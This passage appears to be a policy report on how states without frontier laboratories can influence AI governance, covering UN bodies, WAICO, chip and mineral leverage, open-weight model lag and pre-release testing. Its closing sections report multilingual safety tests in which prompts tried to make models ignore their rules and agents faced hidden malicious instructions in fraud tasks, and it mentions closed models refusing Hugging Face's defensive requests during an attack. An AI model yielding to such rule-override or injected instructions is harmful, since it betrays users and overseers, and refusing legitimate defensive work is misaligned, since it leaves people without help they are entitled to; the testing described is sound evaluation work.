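The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, so at least 153 UN member states have no national on it. The members were chosen from over 2,600 candidates and serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. The secretary-general proposed the members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Each year the Panel gives the Dialogue an assessment of existing research.

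| UN body | Who takes part | What it can produce | Level for a state such as Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | All member states, companies, researchers, civil society | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs | Consulted |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Assessments of the evidence | Informed of the findings; deciding, with one vote, on who sits |
| General Assembly | All 193 member states | Recommendations to governments | Deciding, but only on the recommendation |

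Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel can set a capability threshold. The resolution requires the Panel's report to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The Panel could therefore report that users get past a certain safeguard in one attempt out of fifty, but it could not tell governments that this rate is too high. The Dialogue could discuss whether it is, but has no way of deciding. The Assembly could vote for a threshold, though only as a recommendation that no developer would have to follow.

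### What governments asked for

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN invited written submissions and received more than 1,500. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

The simplest explanation is that poorer states want computers, training and access to models more than they want a vote on thresholds. The statements in Geneva, which emphasised access, fit that explanation. If it is right, a seat in the Dialogue will disappoint these states, because the Dialogue is a discussion forum and has no computers to give them.

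However, the ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Rich governments could also write to the UN, so the government submissions do not show what poorer states alone want. People outside government who write to the UN about AI may be unusually worried about its dangers.

Capacity and safety also overlap. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, count testing tools, trained regulators and evaluations in local languages as part of capacity. They argue that when a regulator in South-East Asia cannot evaluate a frontier model, harms there go undetected, which is a problem for everyone. Governments without their own experts also negotiate badly with developers and may let foreign consultants write their laws. An Indonesian official who accepted this argument could put capacity first because she cared about safety.

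Still, the governments' ranking makes a bad bargain more likely, because rich states can grant requests for capacity more easily than requests for a say in the rules. Training fifty officials in Jakarta would cost Germany or the United States some money, but they would give up no control over any model. The officials might then spend their careers applying thresholds that Indonesia had no part in writing. Indonesia would do better to ask for help that brings influence, such as posts for its own testers in an institute that examines models before release.

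### Seventy-nine votes

In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and gives every member state an equal vote, adopted Russia's draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site CNews. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes a monopoly of the technology by a few companies and states. It also supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026).

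Fifteen members did not vote, and the text passed with 79 votes, about 41% of UN members. That was enough because abstentions do not count. But the 79 votes were 58% of those cast for or against, short of the two-thirds that the Assembly requires on questions it treats as important.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that Western states had rejected even this simple text because they wanted to delay important decisions, but some governments may have objected more to the sponsors than to the text. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that also urged help for developing countries, with the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Developing countries can evidently win a large majority for wider access if they choose their wording and sponsors well.

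Even a large majority in the General Assembly would not change which models a bank in Jakarta can use. Most frontier developers are in the United States, which told the Security Council in September that it rejected global governance of AI. The Assembly has more control over its own bodies. A majority could ask the Panel to compare the thresholds that developers use and report how well each one predicts harm. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it could not block such a request, although the companies could refuse to give the Panel unpublished data.

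### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's government proposed its own organisation in July 2025. According to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), it wanted to answer developing countries' call to narrow the divide in digital technology and AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). They include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Indonesia and Kazakhstan also signed.

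More states signed within weeks. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November the foreign ministry's spokesman counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

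The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is not part of the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and its headquarters will be in Shanghai. China was the first member to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. The Russian site Klerk.ru (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so WAICO's legal start date is uncertain. In early November the Chinese ministry still spoke of preparing WAICO for operation.

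WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, an organisation of post-Soviet communications authorities. The work on standards could become important if it leads to a common test for dangerous abilities, but it might produce only common data formats. The listed functions do not include capability thresholds or release controls.

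The value of a seat depends mainly on how members vote, who pays and who chooses the staff. Neither Xinhua nor RCC covers these points in its account of the founding. If each member has one vote and the budget does not depend on one government, Brazil has the same formal weight as China. The other 37 members may have little influence if votes follow contributions and China contributes most.

China's informal influence is easier to judge. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and is the agreement's depositary, which means it keeps the signed documents. That last role is clerical, but a host government is well placed to supply staff and shape the agenda. China is also the only member with a company on Sexton's list of frontier developers. Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan should be able to help draft whatever standards the organisation writes, but it is unclear whether they can decide anything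 against China's wishes. India has not joined and is only kept informed.

### The Chinese case and the sceptics

In *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily argues that AI governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. The last complaint is well founded. The network of safety institutes, for instance, has only one African member and no Latin American one. Brazil, however, was a founding member of WAICO.

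As a permanent organisation, WAICO could also do more than the Dialogue, which meets once a year. If it gets offices and staff, its members can keep working on a draft throughout the year.

*Waico*, a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, says Western observers have tended to see the organisation as a show because no G7 or EU state signed the agreement. The commentary argues that WAICO can still influence how countries use AI without any formal authority. If its members adopted common technical standards that happened to suit Chinese open-weight models, a ministry in Addis Ababa would find those models the easiest to install and maintain, and would get whatever safeguards their developers had chosen.

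The first aim the Chinese government gave for the organisation in 2025 was to create a platform for matching supply with demand (China Daily, 2025). China is probably the largest supplier of AI among the members, so the platform would benefit its companies. Ethiopia may welcome a supplier that charges less than American ones. But an organisation that promotes a product is poorly suited to decide when it is too dangerous to release.

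WAICO's members can find out how much influence they have by proposing a rule that would bind a Chinese laboratory. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks by the summer of 2026. Brazil and Indonesia could propose that WAICO promote no frontier model until its developer has published one. Beijing would find it hard to argue that this would help American competitors, since most of them already publish theirs. If China rejected even this proposal, Brazil would have little reason to expect a say in more important decisions.

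Even if China were generous, WAICO could do little about thresholds because, without American or French developers, its standards would bind at most the Chinese share of frontier models. That share matters to the members because they can download Chinese models without US permission. If the United States and China agreed to restrict open weights, WAICO would be a natural place for Indonesia to demand a hearing first.

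### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the signing of the WAICO agreement. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, calls Kazakhstan a rare example of a country trying to bridge the two groups. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at the launch and said WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI.

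Kazakhstan has something to gain from each side. In 2026 its government signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data centre valley". The country has cheap electricity for data centres and minerals used in AI hardware. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Kazakhstan hopes WAICO will give it a voice in AI standards, which Pax Silica does not offer.

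The US State Department has warned against this combination, saying that Washington could not treat a Pax Silica member as trusted if that member was "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a rival vision of advanced AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that major countries should not own AI, and that the two powers should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

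Almost everything in the American warning depends on the meaning of "substantively". Kazakhstan may already have crossed the line by signing the agreement, or it might cross it only by adopting a WAICO standard or sharing what it learns in one group with the other. Washington is understandably worried about information, because partners who discuss secure supply chains do not want the details to reach Beijing. It could address this with a confidentiality rule. A ban on taking part in a rival organisation goes further, because Kazakhstan would have to give up a seat where it may help write standards in return for membership of a group whose text it did not write.

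If Kazakhstan ignores the warning, Washington could make it harder for the country to get licences for the advanced American chips that the "valley" will need. The former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging" but that her country is in a "very precarious spot".

Other governments also want to avoid the choice. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said Indonesia should be able to join both systems and choose the better one. Singapore, an early signatory of Pax Silica, says it is considering joining WAICO. If it did, Washington would have to decide whether its warning also applied to a country that has its own safety institute and where Anthropic is opening an office. WAICO would gain a member that could help design serious tests.

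### From statements to drafts

A week before the Geneva meeting, Bąk and colleagues predicted that a diplomat would declare there that AI must benefit all of humanity. Universal forums produce many such statements because they are hard to disagree with. A text that every government has to accept can contain only what the most reluctant one will tolerate. A vote can adopt a text over the objections of reluctant governments, but they can then ignore it, as the United States could with the Russian resolution.

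Bąk and colleagues want the Dialogue to do regular work between its meetings. It would choose a few priority subjects, called workstreams, and appoint stewards from different regions to be responsible for each one. The stewards would report on a fixed cycle, and people outside government would have a formal way to submit evidence. The model they suggest is the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns to have their human rights records examined by other states. (A state under review can decline the recommendations it receives, so the process depends on publicity and repetition.)

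They also want a permanent workstream on catastrophic and frontier risks. It could commission independent technical assessments, and governments and researchers from developing countries would help write the lists of risks rather than inherit them from frontier laboratories. Kenya could use it to make its case for a threshold on mass fraud. A steward would be responsible for a draft, an outside laboratory could assess how much current models help fraudsters, and other governments would have to respond to a text by a known date.

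The Seoul promise on thresholds had no such body to oversee it. The workstream would not give the UN power over developers, but a parliament such as Brazil's or Kenya's could turn a published draft threshold into law. A company that set itself a laxer threshold might also have to explain why.

The proposal would weaken the principle of equal seats, because 193 states cannot all write the draft. If the Dialogue appointed one steward from each of the UN's five regional groups, Kenya would share a steward with 53 other African states. India, Indonesia and Kazakhstan would have to compete with China for the Asia-Pacific group's single place. Most states would still only be consulted, though they would at least have a draft to comment on.

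## Do states without frontier laboratories have leverage?

A UN draft on thresholds would matter to a frontier developer only if the company stood to lose something by ignoring it. A state has leverage when it can withhold something that a developer, or the developer's government, wants. Supporters of the American position tend to assume that other states have too little leverage to matter, while supporters of a bloc think the customers in its member states would give it enough.

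A state can use leverage to get access to a model for its own hospitals and banks, or to influence the thresholds at which developers must withhold a dangerous model. Most studies of middle powers are about access, and a threat that wins access may be useless for influencing thresholds.

### Customers and public budgets

Closed models still earn most of the money, including 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Governments are large potential customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts yearly purchases by public authorities in the EU at about €2 trillion, or 13.6% of the EU's output, though AI is only a small part of that.

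Few other markets are so large. Brazil produces about 2% of the world's output, Indonesia a little over 1% and Kenya about 0.1%. Their shares of frontier developers' revenue are probably smaller still, because rich countries spend more on software.

Even so, Italy, a medium-sized market, has won concessions. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Italy's economy is only slightly larger than Brazil's, but other EU states could have enforced the same privacy law, and the changes were cheap. Delaying a model for three months would cost a developer far more. Italians also went without ChatGPT during the dispute.

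### Chipmaking equipment and fabrication

America's allies hold the strongest positions in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

If the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales until Washington gave the Dutch government a vote on capability thresholds, the pressure would build slowly, because American laboratories would keep their chips and chip factories would keep running their existing machines. ASML would lose sales at once. Its machines also contain American parts, including the light source, so Washington could retaliate directly.

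The Dutch government has used its position in chipmaking to support American policy, keeping the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019 at Washington's urging. No government appears to have used such a position to demand a say over a model's release. Malaysia packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips, by a common estimate, but its ministers responded to the November chip rule by promising to comply.

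### Sites, power and capital

The United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the computing power behind frontier models, according to the National Law Review. Developers still want investors and sites abroad with cheap electricity, and the Gulf states offer both. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) reports that Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025.

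The Emirates have probably gained the most from this kind of leverage, since BIS wrote a chip rule specifically for them in July 2026. The rule gave them easier access to chips but no part in deciding which models are too dangerous.

A state that hosts data centres could ask for more. A government can change the terms once an oil company has drilled its wells, but it has less leverage over a data centre's owner, because the chips lose value within a few years and the owner can move customers' work elsewhere. If Indonesia threatened to close a data centre, it might be left with an empty building. Requiring every operator on its territory to report serious incidents would be safer.

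Hosting data centres can also be dangerous. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates (Gupta, 2026, *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*).

### Minerals

China has used minerals as leverage more effectively than any other state. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of them. The same month, BIS imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but sales resumed in July. The National Law Review notes that no public document explained the reversal. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said at the time that the chips were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia had also taken a $5.5 billion charge and lobbied hard, so minerals may not have been the only cause.

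Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel and has banned exports of raw ore since 2020. The ban drew in smelters, many of them Chinese-owned. In a July 2025 trade framework, Indonesia promised to lift restrictions on critical minerals bound for the United States in return for a lower tariff. It has used nickel to get factories and better trade terms, and a demand about AI thresholds would compete with goals like those.

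Nickel is also a poor tool for influencing an AI laboratory, since most of it goes into stainless steel and batteries. Brazil supplies about 90% of the world's niobium, but niobium is mainly used to strengthen steel. Kazakhstan mines about 40% of the world's uranium, which could matter more as data centres turn to nuclear power. But reactors run for a year or more between refuellings, so a halt in exports would hurt Kazakh miners long before it affected a laboratory.

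### Researchers and votes

Nearly 70% of the world's top AI researchers are in the United States and China, according to *Digital swing states* in the Hindustan Times. India trains many engineers, but a democratic government can hardly stop them from taking jobs in California. It can hire some of them to test models, which would build capacity but put little immediate pressure on anyone.

Votes are a less risky form of leverage. The G20 works by consensus, so Brazil, India or Indonesia could use the December summit in Florida to block any text that rules out new AI oversight bodies. Washington might retaliate over trade, but none of the three would lose access to a model its hospitals use. Blocking the text would leave open whether to create such bodies, but it would not set a capability threshold.

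Some states try to gain influence by staying on good terms with both the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as go-betweens. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, recommends a similar balance for South-East Asia, because aligning with only one power would leave the region with fewer choices and in more danger. The record so far is mixed. Singapore brought Chinese and American researchers together on a shared safety agenda, but BIS still put it on the list of five.

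### The Carnegie scenarios and the Brookings strategy

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sorts possible futures by how quickly the best models improve and how far they are ahead of open-weight and other inexpensive models, a gap it calls the "frontier premium". Fast or slow progress, combined with a large or small gap, gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The researchers look for policies that would work in several of these scenarios instead of predicting which one will arrive. They concede that the two variables are linked, since expensive scaling could both speed up progress and widen the gap.

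In Chokepoint World, AI advances quickly and the leaders stay far ahead. Laboratories learn to stop rivals from using their models' outputs to train cheaper ones, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best models, as it briefly did in June. A middle power's best protection may be to supply something the United States cannot easily replace. Winter-Levy and his co-authors find such chokepoints useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

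The Brookings essay argues for a single strategy, "modular sovereignty", using figures from other sources. Its case is that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but a group could pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each member kept control of its own applications. Japan, South Korea and Europe would form the core. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to the group's products, especially for power grids, hospitals and other critical services.

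Brookings expects Washington to object, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contracts or imposing tariffs. The essay proposes building on Japan's Noetra project, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and would therefore remain exposed to American law.

The two studies differ most over threats. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise states to find supply positions that they can use to secure access. Brookings says Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use such positions to exert pressure, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. The difference may be small in practice, since depending on a supplier it can't replace gives Washington a reason for restraint even if nobody makes a threat. The Brookings strategy also relies on industrial AI, where American platforms are less entrenched. In Chokepoint World, the Brookings coalition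 could have excellent factory robots and still lack the model it needs to defend its power grid.

Neither strategy offers much to Kenya. Under the Brookings plan, members would get rights in return for money, technology, energy, data or market access, so a small contributor would get little. The essay names India as a possible later member, but not Kenya, Indonesia, Brazil or Kazakhstan. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, says middle powers hold "real cards", but its examples are Britain, Japan, Singapore and similar countries. They include none of these five, though the paper says the list is open.

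### How far open-weight models trail

A state that loses access to the best model can fall back on an open-weight one, so the size of the gap between the two matters a great deal. Measurements of it from 2026 range from about three to eight months.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
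| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, data to 1 September | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, benchmark scores | 93 days |

The National Law Review reports the CAISI findings, and Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's figure and Epoch's general one. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the cyber estimate, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the last figure. The tests differ, so the table does not prove that the gap is closing. Mozilla also campaigns for open models. It estimates that closed models can handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months. A model 4.4 months behind would therefore manage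 tasks of roughly 5 to 7 hours.

Chinese models' share of the tokens that companies process through OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report that relays other researchers' figures. The earlier revenue figure covers a different period, but the two figures together suggest that many customers use cheap Chinese models for bulk work and pay more for closed models when quality matters.

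#### A way round release controls

On one reading, these open models free other states from American release controls. Washington cannot recall a copy of GLM-5.2 that a bank in Nairobi has already downloaded. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, calls open models' catch-up the "great equalizer, for now" and argues that most states can get enough capability without building a frontier model. During the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, safeguards in closed frontier models blocked the company's requests for help, so it defended itself with a Chinese GLM model, according to @IT.

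But a state needs chips to run a downloaded model. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 accelerators, and models that fit on one server score much lower, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an Indonesian or Brazilian ministry, but not to a Kenyan one. Kenya therefore depends less than Brazil on American permission to run open-weight models, although it can less easily afford the machines.

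The supply of new models could also shrink. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. Chinese laboratories must register models with the state before release, so Beijing could block future releases, though it could not recall existing copies. In July the White House hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. A bank in Jakarta that does business in New York would have to take such sanctions seriously.

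#### A hole in the threshold

On the other reading, open-weight models weaken any threshold that covers only closed ones. The American order concerns cyber attack, for which Epoch's gap between closed and open-weight models is 6 to 7 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a gap of that size would put an open-weight equivalent in October or November. This is only a rough guide, because an average lag on an index can't predict the result of one test. A release control on a closed model would then give hospitals about half a year to fix their systems before criminals could download something similar. The control would be worth having, but it would only delay criminals' access, and a state whose clinics patch slowly would gain less from it.

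Both readings are correct, and together they limit what a state can gain by threatening to switch suppliers. The Hindustan Times commentary argues that a group of middle powers could respond to American restrictions by turning to open-weight models, and that threatening to do so would win them better terms. The threat might win better access. But if Brazil demanded a stricter threshold and threatened to switch to a Chinese model with no published threshold, a developer could reply that switching would make Brazil less safe. Brazil would have to hold the open model to the same condition.

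If the gap widened, the fallback would lose much of its value. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a future in which the best AI produces the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader keeps pulling away. The lags measured in 2026 do not show that happening yet, but they cover only models that outsiders can test, and a laboratory may keep a better one to itself.

### What restored access to Fable 5

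The 19-day suspension in June is the best available test of whether foreign pressure works on Washington. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to Winter-Levy. Close allies therefore stood to lose that access, and Macron complained to Trump in person.

Anthropic's concession fits the pattern of restored access better than allied pressure does. Fable 5 came back after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards that had worried officials. If allied pressure had been decisive, the allies should also have regained Mythos, the model they had lost, but in July it was still limited to approved American institutions.

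This evidence isn't conclusive. American businesses had lost both models too, and their complaints may have counted for more than Macron's complaints or the changes Anthropic made. No official appears to have explained the decision in public. Allied governments may also have helped bring about the exception for trusted partners. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, though it is unclear what changed in between. No public evidence suggests that Kenya, Indonesia or Brazil influenced the outcome.

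### Alone and in a group

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya "wield meaningful regional influence" and that American AI strategy has mostly overlooked them. The three countries could withhold quite different things.

| | Kenya | Indonesia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | About 0.1% | A little over 1% | About 2% |
| Main physical resource | Geothermal power | Nickel | Niobium |
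| Licence for ordinary orders of advanced chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Useful seat | Network of safety institutes | G20, WAICO | G20, WAICO |

The earlier calculation for a bloc assumed that a developer that refused a condition would lose a year of sales there. The same calculation can be done for single countries, using their shares of world output in place of the invented revenue shares. The most expensive condition a developer would accept from Kenya would then cost it less than half a day of its worldwide revenue. The limit is about four days for Indonesia and about a week for Brazil.

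India produces about 3.5% of the world's output and Kazakhstan about a quarter of one per cent, so the five together could impose a condition costing about 25 days of revenue. Adding the EU, which produces about 18%, raises the figure to about three months. Only the larger group could plausibly demand a long test before release, and every member would have to be willing to go without the model. The estimate overstates the leverage of poorer countries if, as is probable, their share of spending on AI is below their share of output.

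Acting alone, Brazil could still ask for things that cost a developer far less than a week's revenue, such as a copy of its EU risk assessment or a warning when an agent has entered a Brazilian network. Italy succeeded with a request of this kind. Kenya would struggle to get even these if the developer had to set up an office in Nairobi to comply. It would do better asking jointly with Brazil and Indonesia, so that one document and one contact point served all three.

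## Can a state judge a threshold it cannot test?

If Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia obtained a developer's EU risk assessment, each government would have to decide whether to believe it. If the assessment put a model just below the threshold for cyber attack, a Kenyan official could check the arithmetic but could not run the model before its release to check the result.

A state can decide how much harm to accept without being able to test for it, just as parliaments set limits on lead in drinking water without running laboratories. Supporters of the safety institutes can object that a vote on a threshold means little if the voters cannot test. That objection is stronger for AI than for water, because any competent chemist can sample tap water, whereas only the people a developer lets in can test an unreleased model. Kenya, for example, can decide for itself that a one-in-ten chance of a successful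 attack on a hospital is too high, but it still needs to know what the testers counted as a success and to have a reason to trust them.

### What a test takes

To find out whether a model is too dangerous to release, testers need access before release to a version with its usual safeguards switched off. A refusal to help with an attack shows only that the safeguard worked that time. Testers learn more if they can also see the model's internal calculations, but such access makes the model easier to steal, so developers want to know how secure the testers' computers are.

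Qualified testers are hard to find. Testing for biological risk requires biologists who can tell a workable procedure from one that is plausible but wrong, and testing for cyber risk requires people who can build a realistic network for the model to attack. Both kinds of test need secure premises because the test material can be dangerous.

Running a test can be cheap by comparison. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public comparison of AI agents spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. Frontier cyber tests cost more. A hundred runs of the British network attack test, enough to narrow the margin of error to about ten percentage points, could use 10 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the runs would cost $100,000, which Kenya could afford.

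The price also depends on the software testers build around the model. In another comparison Hugging Face cites, the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Whoever specifies a set-up in an evaluation standard therefore also decides who can afford to follow it.

Testing for several dangers, and repeating the tests as new models appear, is much more expensive. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that a thorough evaluation of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. He also noted that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. A poor state could wait a year and repeat a test for a fraction of the price, but by then the same capability would also be cheaper for criminals.

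UK AISI is the best-funded example. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The same year, India set aside about 200 million rupees, then worth roughly $2.5 million, for the "safe and trusted" part of its national AI programme, which later included its safety institute.

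Kenya does not appear to have published a budget for its testers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a clue to their number by listing the contributors to the network's second joint test in what look like national groups. Kenya's group seems to have four people, as many as Britain's, while Singapore, which led the exercise, had twelve.

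According to AISI's summary, the French institute advises testers with few resources to start from the decision they want to inform and ask which result would change it. They should then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Kenya, for example, might skip most frontier testing and check whether a model its tax office wants to buy would help with fraud in Swahili.

### Who gets in before release

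Even a large budget does not guarantee access to models. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, and made clear that nobody outside the United States had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

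Three weeks later the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also describes the request as being about who tested first. Asking to test first is easier to defend than a ban, since Washington would have to act if a test went badly. However, the companies launched the models on 22 September, and a British test that had to wait could easily come too late for the release.

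On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had apparently lost its early access and regained it within weeks, without any change in either country's law.

Singapore signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in October. It covers testing and evaluation but gives Singapore no priority access before commercial release, according to Anthropic's regional policy head, Michael Sellitto, in The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. He also promised to tell governments about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves Anthropic to decide how fast is responsible. Singapore's national security minister, K Shanmugam, had asked for "full transparency immediately", according to CNA's *Anthropic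 opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*.

The table shows what access rests on in several places.

| Tester | Models | Basis | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Voluntary arrangements | Tests before release, when the company agrees and Washington does not object |
| Singapore | Anthropic's | Memorandum, October 2026 | Testing, without priority access before release |
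| Singapore | Microsoft's | Memorandum, June 2026 | Exchange of testing practices |
| Canada | Cohere's | Memorandum | Cooperation on research and testing |
| European Union | Any general-purpose model sold there | Law | Power to demand access, backed by fines |

Memorandums of this kind normally bind neither side. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) describes the one with Microsoft, and *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada) mentions the one with Cohere. The EU is the only tester in the table with a legal right of access, and that right is strongest once a model is on sale. China has similar power over its own developers, who must register models before release, but none over American developers.

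There is no public evidence that Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya or Kazakhstan has tested an American frontier model before release. At that stage they are informed at most. They can test open-weight models without permission once the weights are released, if they have the chips. Since the American framework does not cover these models, such tests could fill a gap.

### Three joint tests

The network of safety institutes has also relied on open-weight models in its joint tests, partly because every member can use them.

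| Date | Models tested | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Arithmetic, reading and general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Safeguards and cyber skills |
| July 2025 | Four, unnamed | 9 | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents, and cyber skills |

The first was a trial run, led by the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan. According to Korea AISI, it showed that testing in several languages was feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

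#### Safeguards in ten languages

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Another AI model graded the answers as acceptable or not, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

The two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15%. The gap was widest for attempts to make a model ignore its rules. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. Vij and colleagues also found that the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between them would need the Swahili figures as well as the averages. Both models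 protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic grader in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. A common cause was that the grader passed answers because they began with a warning, even though they went on to give harmful help.

Reviewers with local knowledge also found bad questions. The Canadian reviewers, who handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law, because his copyright there expired in 2016. A tester therefore has to know which country's law applies before marking an answer as a failure.

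#### Kenya's ten fraud tasks

The third test gave AI agents simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. Kenya wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in its material, or handled a risky request safely.

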